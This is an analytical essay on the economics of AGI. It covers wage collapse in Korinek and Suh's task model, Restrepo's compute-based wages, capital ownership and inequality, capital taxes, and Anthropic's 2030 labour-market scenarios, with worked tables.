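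If length were all that made work difficult, human tasks would have an upper bound of about 80,000 hours, the length of a career. If METR's trend continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years, and to a career in about three and a half. That would fit the five-year scenario better than the 20-year one.

This is a long extrapolation from largely software tasks, which the machines complete only half the time. It also leaves out whatever makes short tasks hard. Most of what a nurse or a plumber does takes far less than 27 hours, and machines still can't do much of it. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of how fast the automation index is rising, but weak evidence of what share of the economy's tasks lies below it.

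Physical work is one reason that share may be small. Korinek told Greenberg (2026), in *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that this equals 10 to 20 percent of all tasks in the model, and that AI automated them all at once. The automated share would rise from 60.8 percent to between 71 and 81 percent, still below the 82.1 percent at which wages collapse with today's capital. Wages would still fall, and steeply at the upper end of that range. The true share of cognitive tasks is probably higher, because jobs that involve physical work also include many cognitive tasks.

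In an April 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Korinek guessed that robots would catch up a year or two after AGI, since AI would help design them. But he had written earlier, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, that robots able to do any human task would probably take more than five years. By that estimate, the simulation that automates every task in the economy within five years looks too fast.

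Law and taste could reserve some tasks for people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh accept this as another reading of the unbounded distribution, in which society may decide not to automate some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024) lists lasting niches for people in sport, the arts, religion, work that depends on human connection, and the oversight of AI, but does not estimate how much work they contain. The amount matters because a few such jobs would not be enough to keep all labour scarce.

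The evidence favours the view that there is a limit to what people can do by thinking, and machines seem to be getting close to it in work that is easy to check. That makes it difficult to defend the business-as-usual scenario by arguing that human thought has no limit. A better defence would rely on physical work, law and taste, which is why the burst scenario deserves more attention than it usually gets.

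### The odds Korinek has given

The 2024 paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. Korinek gave rough odds in the 2023 article and in talks, but only for business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within three to five years. He gave each more than 10 percent in 2023 and again in October 2024, in his annual lecture at the Joint Vienna Institute.

He commits to very little with these odds. If each of the three scenarios has more than a 10 percent chance, any one of them could have a chance anywhere between 10 and 80 percent, so the odds don't show how he ranks the three by likelihood.

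In Korinek's April 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, the slower scenario reached AGI in 10 to 20 years and the faster one in two to five. Two months later, his slides for a European workshop, *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2025), shortened these timelines to about ten years and one to five years. Neither talk gave probabilities for the scenarios.

Korinek said in San Francisco that the fastest scenario was probably the closest to what the leading AI companies were predicting. In September 2025 he told Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, that his best guess was that the companies were "not too wrong" about their public timelines. Together, these remarks suggest that he leaned towards the fastest scenario, although he has not given it a probability. He was on Anthropic's economic advisory council at the time of the interview.

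The text of the 2024 slides lists scenarios with dates and odds, followed by signs that AGI might be coming, but the text of the June 2026 slides for the Bank of England has no such list. It describes the symptoms of an AI take-off, as well as a human economy and an AI economy developing side by side. It also reports a project to measure the size of the AI economy. Much more of the 2026 material concerns what a central bank or a finance ministry should do.

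Korinek kept almost the same list of jobs that might remain for people. In 2024 he wrote that AGI and robots would ultimately be able to perform any cognitive or physical task that humans can, but in 2026 he added the condition "if we let them".

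## Must wages collapse once machines can do everything?

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage falls to 0.50 once machines can do every task, however much households save. By contrast, Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, found that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to make every worker's wage fall. It raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the data. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the supply of capital.

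### If capital stays cheap, the average wage can't fall

To reach their result, Caselli and Manning assume that firms compete with one another, that doubling all of a firm's inputs doubles its output, and that savers supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return.

Suppose a firm employs ten workers, rents some machines and just breaks even. A new technology then arrives that nobody has to use. If wages fell and machine rents didn't, anyone could make a profit by hiring ten workers and renting the old kind of machines. Firms would do this until competition pushed wages back up. If machines also became cheaper to rent, the old firm would have money left over, and competition would pass it on to the workers.

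When the ten workers have different skills, the argument applies only to their combined pay. Some may lose, as long as the others together gain at least as much. Average pay can therefore rise even if pay falls sharply for some workers, such as translators.

Korinek and Suh include this case in their Proposition 5 as an upper limit on wages. The limit is what workers would earn if households always built enough machines to hold the return on capital at the lowest level savers accept. In their calibration, that return is 14 percent a year, of which 10 percentage points replace worn-out machines and 4 pay savers for waiting. The table compares this limit with the fixed-capital wage.

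| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Wage if the return stays at 14% | Capital per worker needed to keep it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.20 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 4.16 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 49.5 | 357 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1,134 | 8,900 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | No finite amount |

As long as even 1 percent of tasks still needs people, automation raises wages in the third column, as Caselli and Manning would expect. When machines take over the last task, the wage drops at once from its highest level to 0.50.

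The fourth column shows why the drop occurs. As human tasks dwindle, it takes more machines to bring the return on capital down to 14 percent. When no human tasks remain, each additional machine adds 0.5 units of output a year, however many there already are, so more saving cannot lower the return. The argument assumes that the return on capital stays unchanged, which is then impossible. A firm could still go back to the old methods, but it would have to pay 50 percent a year for its machines, and at that rate it could pay its workers at most 0.50.

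Real economies would fall short of the third column well before machines could do every task. In the scenario with AGI in 20 years, machines can do 90 percent of tasks after about 15 years, and the economy would by then need 19 times its original capital per worker. Savers also want a higher return when they expect to be richer later. In this calibration, each percentage point of growth raises the return they require by two points, so at 5 percent growth they would require 24 percent instead of 14. Caselli and Manning's premise suits an economy in which interest rates return to their old level after each invention, but it is a poor fit for a growth take-off.

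### Pay tied to the cost of computation

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter written for the 2026 NBER volume, Restrepo (2025) takes AGI as given and examines what people would earn. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with computers. Each kind of work still uses compute (computing power), and the economy's supply of it is finite at any given time but grows without limit. For physical work, compute means a combination of computing power and energy.

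Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Likely examples are growing food, producing energy, science and policing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which Restrepo's July 2025 draft called accessory work. This might include crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

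Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. From then on, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute their work saves, which is the compute needed to replace them multiplied by the output that a unit of compute could produce elsewhere.

The toy economy from earlier, with output 2 / (1/x + 1/z), shows why this can be good for workers. Without machines, one worker splits the day equally between the two tasks, and both output and the wage are 0.5. Suppose computers can do a unit of the first task with 1 unit of compute and a unit of the second with 9. One unit of compute, divided optimally between the tasks, produces 1/4 of a unit of x and 1/12 of a unit of z, which together make 1/8 of a unit of output. A worker who does only the second task saves 9 units of compute, worth 9/8 units of output, so the wage more than doubles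 to 1.125 even though computers can do both tasks.

The gain comes from workers dropping the task that computers can do with little compute and specialising in the one that needs a lot. If both tasks needed the same amount of compute, the wage would stay at 0.5. Korinek and Suh assume equal requirements, since in their model one unit of capital replaces one worker in every automated task. Their wage after the collapse is therefore no higher than in an economy with no machines. Actual requirements surely differ a great deal between tasks, as the contrast between adding numbers and walking over rough ground suggests, so their assumption probably makes the final wage too low.

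Restrepo's general proof resembles the argument about the old firm. If total wages were lower after AGI than before, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as people used to and earn the old wages. In a competitive economy, workers would take any such opportunity to earn more, so total wages must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

One weakness of this comparison is that the earlier economy in the proof uses only human labour, while today's workers owe much of their pay to machines. To pay today's wages, a zone would need today's machines and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources. Machines are not finite in the long run, but after AGI they may be permanently expensive to rent, which has the same effect. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, a zone that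 rents its machines can pay only 0.50, but if its workers own the machines, they can still produce 2.14 each, as before. The proof therefore guarantees that AGI leaves workers as a group better off than people without machines, and guarantees more only if workers own capital.

Even where wages rise, labour's share of income tends to zero, because pay depends on the cost of replacing a person while output grows with compute. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that the world's computers together perform about 10^21, and that the long-run limit for compute could be as high as 10^54. A billion workers would then perform at least 10^25 operations per second, ten thousand times as many as the computers. The labour share could therefore remain substantial for some time after AGI is invented, until compute had grown by many orders of magnitude.

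Supplementary work is no exception. People still do some of it, but only because so many are available that their pay is below the cost of replacing them. If those wages rose far enough, firms would use computers instead. Restrepo applies the same reasoning to a therapist's human touch, arguing that enough compute could make up for its absence, perhaps at a prohibitive cost.

Trade theory also does not guarantee that machines would leave some necessary work to humans. People often infer that it does because David Ricardo showed that two countries gain by trading even if one of them is better at making everything. But Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is very large, it makes both goods and sets their prices, and only the small partner specialises. People still gain from trading with machines, but machines also do every kind of necessary work that people do.

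How smoothly wages reach their final level depends on whether the algorithms or the compute comes first. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and algorithms arrive one at a time, the last people able to do some necessary job earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as an algorithm can do the job. This is the same drop as in the last row of the table, but it happens to one profession at a time.

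### What land and minerals do to wages

All the high wages in the table require capital to keep accumulating. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy that needs something nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight. Chips don't count, because factories can produce more of them, although they may be scarce for years.

Each extra machine then has less of the resource to work with, so the return on capital falls until households stop adding machines. Automation continues, and workers crowd into fewer tasks. According to Proposition 10, labour stops being scarce within a finite time even if complex human tasks never run out. The wage ends at the minimum return on capital, 0.14, much lower than the 0.50 in the AGI scenarios.

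They simulate this with the slow automation of the business-as-usual scenario and a resource that receives 10 percent of output. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. These dates depend heavily on how plentiful the resource is. If there is one unit of it per worker, the collapse is centuries away under the same equations and the paper's other parameter values.

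In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income, and they see few signs of that share rising. Restrepo adds that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Proposition 10 is therefore a good reason to doubt that wages could grow for ever, but a poor guide to this century. The proposition also assumes that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. If humans always do some of the work, a fixed resource still ends wage growth, but wages need not collapse.

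### Jobs reserved for people

People could simply decide to keep some jobs for themselves, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs".

In the table, if 5 percent of tasks stay human forever, wages can rise to 49.5, about 35 times their starting level, once households have built enough machines. Output reaches about 46 times its starting level, and workers receive half of it. Growth then stops because the human tasks limit output. An economy growing at 18 percent a year would pass that level of output in a little over two decades and keep growing.

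Proposition 12 concerns a government that wants the fastest possible wage growth and can slow automation down. With the paper's numbers, the best pace of automation is again 9 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. In a simulation based on the 20-year scenario, the government does nothing until year 14, when machines can already do about 88 percent of tasks, and then holds automation back. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

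If one household owns all the capital, this policy makes no sense, because the household loses more as an owner than it gains as a worker. The policy helps only if workers own little capital and the government can't redistribute income more efficiently.

Reserved jobs may also be hard to defend. Korinek and Suh note that if AI judges were much fairer than human ones, leaving cases to error-prone people might become untenable. A good enough robot priest might be indistinguishable from a human one. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham relays Philip Trammell's objection that high wages are themselves an incentive to automate the work that earns them. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out this incentive, because it assumes automation proceeds at the same speed whatever people earn. The incentive would be strongest where reserving jobs had kept wages highest, so the laws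 reserving those jobs would come under growing pressure.

### Workers with unequal skills

The model so far assumes that every worker can do every human task. In another extension, Korinek and Suh give each worker a limit on how complex a task they can perform. Once machines pass that limit, the worker's labor is worth no more than a machine's. Workers who can do more complex tasks than machines become scarcer, and their pay rises.

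Suppose machines can do 80 percent of tasks and capital is 4.6. If all workers have the same skills, each earns 0.62. If half of them can do only tasks that machines can also do, those workers earn 0.29 and the other half earn 1.89. The average wage is then higher, at 1.09, although total output is 13 percent lower. The skilled half earn more because they are scarce, while the other workers and the owners of capital earn less.

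If task complexity has no upper bound but few people can do ever more complex tasks, a tiny group eventually earns more and more while almost everybody else is paid only what a machine would cost to do the same work. People who invested most in their training lose most when machines can do their work. Their wages could fall even if the average wage rose, as it does in Caselli and Manning's result.

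### Who owns the machines?

Wages are only part of what people live on. In Korinek and Suh's fixed-capital economy, the average household is richer after wages collapse, because it gains more from capital than it loses in wages. Which households gain depends on how the capital is divided.

Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the shares in public companies held by households. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. Shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole, but they are closer than family houses to the kind of asset that would gain from automation. The table divides the capital in Korinek and Suh's model economy in the same proportions.

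| Households | Income at the start | Income after the wage collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 41.1 | 124.7 | +203% |
| Next 9% | 4.6 | 10.5 | +128% |
| Next 40% | 1.51 | 0.85 | −44% |
| Poorest 50% | 1.42 | 0.55 | −61% |
| Everyone, if all own equal amounts | 2.14 | 2.80 | +31% |

Who owns the capital determines whether nine in ten households become much poorer or everybody becomes richer, even with the same technology and the same total output. Growth alone doesn't help a household with no capital and no savings, which stays at 0.50 even as the economy doubles about every four years.

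Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would keep growing. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when machines need workers, adding machines makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable, which limits how much inequality can grow. They cite a review of 77 studies with 2,419 estimates, which found strong evidence that American capital does not easily replace labour. They argue that once machines no longer need workers, this limit disappears and Piketty's claim becomes true.

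The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Differences in what people own would push the figure higher, because poorer households' wealth consists largely of homes and because the fastest-growing AI companies are often private, so small investors can't buy their shares.

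Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that a globally coordinated progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They later clarified that their argument is about shares of income, and that wages might still be very high.

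### Can a tax on capital help workers?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise a great deal but thinks a labour share of zero depends on too many conditions. For labour's share to fall to zero while labour is still worth something, capital has to grow forever. Each additional machine must then earn enough to cover depreciation and the return savers require, however many machines there are. Scarce land would eventually prevent this.

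Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht calculates that if AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, a machine must earn about 33 percent a year to be worth building. In Korinek and Suh's formula, raising depreciation from 10 to 30 percent a year would cut growth after AGI from 18 to 8 percent a year. At 30 percent depreciation, growth would stop if a machine produced only a quarter of its own cost each year.

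Albrecht is less convincing in arguing that labour becomes worthless if capital and labour are perfect substitutes, on the grounds that people then have no comparative advantage in anything. In Restrepo's model, computers can replace people in every task at a fixed rate, yet people keep a comparative advantage in the tasks where replacing them takes the most compute, and they earn a positive wage. Their share of income still tends to zero as compute grows. The important question is whether compute can grow without limit, which Restrepo assumes and Albrecht doubts.

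Albrecht's objection to the tax itself is stronger. Savers demand a certain return after tax. If a tax cuts into that return, they save less, machines become scarcer, and the return before tax rises until savers again get the after-tax return they demand. Workers are left with fewer machines and lower wages. Coordination between countries would stop capital from moving abroad, but it wouldn't prevent the fall in saving.

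A tax on capital lowers wages as long as workers need machines to be productive. In Korinek and Suh's model, a tax during the transition would also make wages collapse sooner, because with less capital, labour stops being scarce at a lower level of automation. After full automation, the wage is 0.50 however much capital exists, so a tax can't lower it further. The tax then reduces growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

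A rough calculation shows how much a tax on capital might slow growth and help people without capital. If a government taxes the return on capital, after depreciation, at 20 percent and divides the money equally, long-run growth falls from 18 to 14 percent a year. A person without capital gets a payment of 0.37 at first, on top of the wage of 0.50. After five or six years, the wage and the payment together exceed the original wage of 1.40. If machines are half as productive, with the starting values adjusted to fit the same data, this takes about twelve years. A moderate tax could thus more than make up for the collapse in wages within years, provided that governments could collect it.

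A single country would have difficulty collecting the tax. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5 percent a year, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country need around a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. At 100 percent, they need a year. A tax on natural resources avoids the problem, since land can't move, but it could raise no more than the 5 percent or so of income that the resources earn. A flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, but it also would not stop the ownership of capital from becoming more concentrated.

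### What AI companies propose

Two AI companies published plans in 2026 for sharing the gains from AI. In a June policy framework for the United States, Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it would give people wage insurance, training and investment accounts funded partly with shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules that slow the displacement of workers, as long as the rules applied to every firm. For unemployment above any historical peak, it lists possible measures without yet advocating them, including higher taxes on capital gains, levies on AI use, a universal basic income and a public fund that owns stakes in AI.

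The accounts address the right problem, but they would have to be large. In Korinek and Suh's economy, a household needs 2.65 units of capital, equal to nearly two years' wages at the start, to avoid losing from the wage collapse. Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow slowly and can't make up for permanent job losses on their own if those losses happen soon.

Using unemployment as the main trigger is a more serious weakness. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still has a job after wages collapse, so the trigger would never go off. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote in November 2026 that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment. Anthropic also asks governments to watch wages and the labour share, which would be better triggers for the most drastic measures.

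In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by how they affect people's welfare and agency, how feasible they are and how well they hold up across scenarios. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title covers twenty-four policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the government pays people below a certain income and reduces the payment as they earn more. Payments would rise if wages fell, even if nobody lost a job. The paper's assessments come from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, so they are weak evidence of how a policy would work in practice. A negative income tax also needs funding, and if wages fell, taxes on them would bring in less as more people qualified for payments.

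The proposals also differ in who would control the capital, which Epoch AI treats as the main difference between plans for sharing wealth after AGI. In a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns the assets and pays out the dividends. Individual accounts give people ownership of the assets, though the rules may limit their right to sell. Such limits would matter more after a wage collapse. People who spend their savings today can rebuild them from wages, but Trammell and Patel warn that neither they nor their heirs could ever expect to recover then.

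## What could happen by 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios?

Korinek and Suh follow their model economy until machines can do everything, but the 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues stops at the start of 2030, largely because it covers only AI's effects on cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robots. More than a third of American workers therefore have jobs that AI doesn't directly affect in any of the three scenarios. Their wages and the average wage rise in all three, but in the extreme scenario the rise in the average wage depends on adding an enormous amount of capital within four years.

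Anthropic, which published the model, develops and sells AI. Korinek is its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the…* (2026). Co-author Charles Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, according to the author note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026). That text is a Chinese translation of an article Jones had finished before Anthropic contacted him. The economists used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a research and writing assistant and took some of their inputs from data on how people use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, according to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). Growth in the extreme scenario is at the top of that range. Anyone can check the algebra, but the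 results depend mostly on inputs the economists chose.

### What goes into a scenario

Five inputs describe AI in each scenario. The first row of the table counts tasks by the wages they earned before AI.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
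| Work done with AI (the two rows above multiplied) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | As in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | As in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The 14 percent comes from data on how people use Claude. For each occupation, the economists calculate the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude substantially, giving half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. This share averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in the others.

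Diffusion is harder to measure. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau. The payments company Ramp found that 56.1 percent of businesses were paying for AI in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. But a firm that pays for AI may use it for only one contract review in twenty. Korinek and colleagues therefore start at 10 percent, a figure based more on judgement than on measurement.

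The economists base their estimates of the productivity gain on field trials and studies of leading firms. Conversations with Claude suggest that AI makes people about five times as productive at a task, but the economists' starting values are only about a quarter of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The evidence on automation is mixed. About half of the use of Claude's chat product, and about three quarters of the use through other companies' software, looks like automation, meaning that the user hands over a task and Claude carries it out. But co-author Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience in September that the company's data looked more like AI adding to skilled people's work than replacing it (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). Both can be true, since a lawyer who has Claude draft a whole contract has automated one task but still decides what the contract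 is for and whether it is any good.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks for people appeared about as fast as old ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, but about half as fast over the next thirty years. The modest scenario assumes that the later pattern continues, while the extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

In the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI rises more than twentyfold in three and a half years. All three scenarios start from the same values in mid-2026 and follow S-shaped curves, with almost all of the difference in GDP appearing after 2027. Inputs such as AI's share of work diverge sooner. By the paper's curves, AI would be doing about 2 percent of human work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. These differences should be visible in direct measurements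 of AI use. Korinek told Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, that he expects it to become clear in the next year or two how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### From AI use to GDP

The paper works through the substantial scenario as an example. AI affects 30 percent of human work, and firms use it 40 percent of the time, so it does 12 percent of the work. Where they use it, the gain is 0.45 in natural logarithms, which is the 57 percent in the table. Human work accounts for 60 percent of the economy's costs. The gain in TFP is therefore

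0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent (2.9 percent in the exact solution). The share of automation doesn't appear in this formula, since a task that gets cheaper saves the same amount whether software does it alone or helps a person do it.

GDP rises by 8.3 percent, much more than TFP, because firms also build more capital as automation moves work from people to machines. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital receives about 40 percent of income, so this adds more than 5 percent to output. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in every scenario.

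| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
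| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The three scenarios roughly span the published forecasts. Acemoglu's forecast falls just below the modest scenario, and the substantial scenario matches what banks and consultancies were predicting in 2023. Korinek and colleagues cite Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios and *AI 2027* as the closest comparisons to the extreme scenario.

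Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) estimates that broadband internet added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. It compares the extreme scenario to China's rise over a quarter of a century, but China grew more slowly than that scenario, averaging nearer 10 percent a year even in its fastest decades. According to Anthropic's interactive guide, the economy would double every four and a half years at 15 percent annual growth, but this extrapolates from a single year. The paper does not show how long such growth could last, and in its model AI can never affect more than the 62 percent of work that is cognitive.

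### Why other workers gain

The model sorts workers into two groups. Workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) make up 62.4 percent of the total. The rest work in all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning.

Designs, permits and accounts complement physical work, so when AI makes them cheaper, demand rises for the physical work that goes with them. Anthropic gives the example of construction projects, which would become more numerous if they cost less to draw up. Demand for builders rises, and so does their pay. Firms also need fewer people in the automated jobs, so workers should move from those jobs into physical work.

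The paper's division of occupations is crude. Anthropic's guide suggests that displaced programmers might become nurses, but the paper counts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, among the cognitive occupations, whose wages fall. Nurses are in that group even though AI can't do the bedside work in the earlier example.

### How people lose their jobs

Movement between groups causes unemployment for two reasons. First, employers are slow to cut pay. If wages for cognitive work fell immediately to the level at which firms wanted to keep everyone, nobody would be laid off. In the model, wages close only half of the gap to that level each year, so firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay.

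Second, it is hard to find a job in a different kind of occupation. Normally, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switch to the other group. Korinek and colleagues calculate from this that looking for work in the other group is 17 percent as effective as looking in one's own. They keep that figure in the modest scenario, but lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

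The lower figures have some support. Unemployed sales and office workers who find a job leave cognitive work 28 percent of the time, but managers and professionals do so only 10 percent of the time, which by itself implies a figure of about 9 percent. There is no comparable evidence for 4 percent, because AI hasn't yet displaced many people. The extreme scenario partly offsets the low figure by having growing occupations advertise jobs to fill half of their shortage each month instead of a tenth.

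As a result, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR.

How much of the damage appears as unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust, and economists don't agree on this. Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with other speeds:

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
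|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half of the gap in a year (main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Half of the gap in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

AI is the same in every row. If wages adjusted immediately, unemployment would be lower than it is now, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. The higher unemployment triggers in Anthropic's policy framework would therefore not be met in this case either.

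### Why workers as a whole gain almost nothing

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI. Workers get 45.2 percent of an economy 1.324 times as large, which comes to 59.8 percent of what GDP would have been. Without AI they would have received 60 percent. (The remaining difference is rounding and a small profit that slow-moving wages leave to firms or take from them.)

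The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs, so total wages are almost unchanged. As a group, cognitive workers earn 31 percent less, while other workers earn about 50 percent more because their wages are higher and more people do their kind of work. Capital income is 81 percent higher.

Total labour income happens to stay almost unchanged with the inputs used, but the result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. If capital is much harder to add than the main case assumes, total labour income falls by about 17 percent. If savers supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, it rises by about 17 percent.

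Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They add that the economy would gain almost three times what cognitive workers would lose, so there would be enough money to compensate them.

This makes compensation look easier than it would be. GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out machines, and an economy with 56 percent more capital has more machines to replace. At the paper's depreciation rate of 5 percent, the extra replacement costs nearly 10 percent of the GDP the country would have had without AI. The remaining gain is about twice the cognitive workers' loss, and part of it must go to the people who paid for the new capital.

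### How scarce would capital have to be for wages to fall?

If savers supplied all the capital firms wanted at an unchanged return, as Caselli and Manning assume, wages in the worked example would rise by 5.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume instead that savers supply more capital only at a higher return, so the rent on capital rises by 4.6 percent and wages rise by only 1.9 percent at full employment.

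The elasticity of capital supply measures how readily savers respond. In the main case it is 3, so a rent 1 percent higher brings forth 3 percent more capital. The paper's equation 12 gives the elasticity below which AI lowers the average wage:

break-even elasticity ≈ [s_K − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))] / s_L

Here s_K and s_L are the initial shares of capital and labour, 0.4 and 0.6, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.5. The share of AI use that is automation is ψ, the number of new human tasks per automated task is ρ, and the gain in logarithms is a. For the extreme scenario, the formula gives

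[0.4 − 0.5 + 0.9 × (1/0.8 − 0.5)] / 0.6 ≈ 1.0

A smaller gain raises the threshold. When software takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the software is barely cheaper than the worker. Firms then need a lot of extra capital for a small saving, and the rising price of capital lowers wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

Equation 12 is an approximation that works best when AI does little of the economy's work. The amount of work AI does isn't even in the formula. Solving the paper's exact equations at full employment gives higher thresholds:

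| Scenario | Break-even elasticity by equation 12 | Break-even elasticity by the exact equations |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Substantial | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Extreme | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The paper's tests confirm that the approximation in equation 12 is too optimistic. At an elasticity of 1, the equation gives almost no change in the average wage in the extreme scenario. In the full model, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than without AI in that scenario and 1.6 percent lower in the substantial scenario. Anthropic's statement that average wages rise in all three scenarios therefore holds for the main case, but not for every elasticity the paper tests.

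Korinek and colleagues get the value of 3 by halving a long-run estimate of about 6. They concede that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that much of the new capital would be computers, which firms can finance from all over the world and install within a year or two.

This is hard to accept for the extreme scenario because it would require so much investment. Capital is worth about three and a half years of output, so increasing it by 56 percent would take nearly two years of output, or about $66 trillion. To build that much between mid-2026 and 2030, the United States would have to invest roughly half of its GDP each year on top of normal investment, unless foreigners paid for much of it. Even at an elasticity of 1, the extra capital would take about a third of GDP each year.

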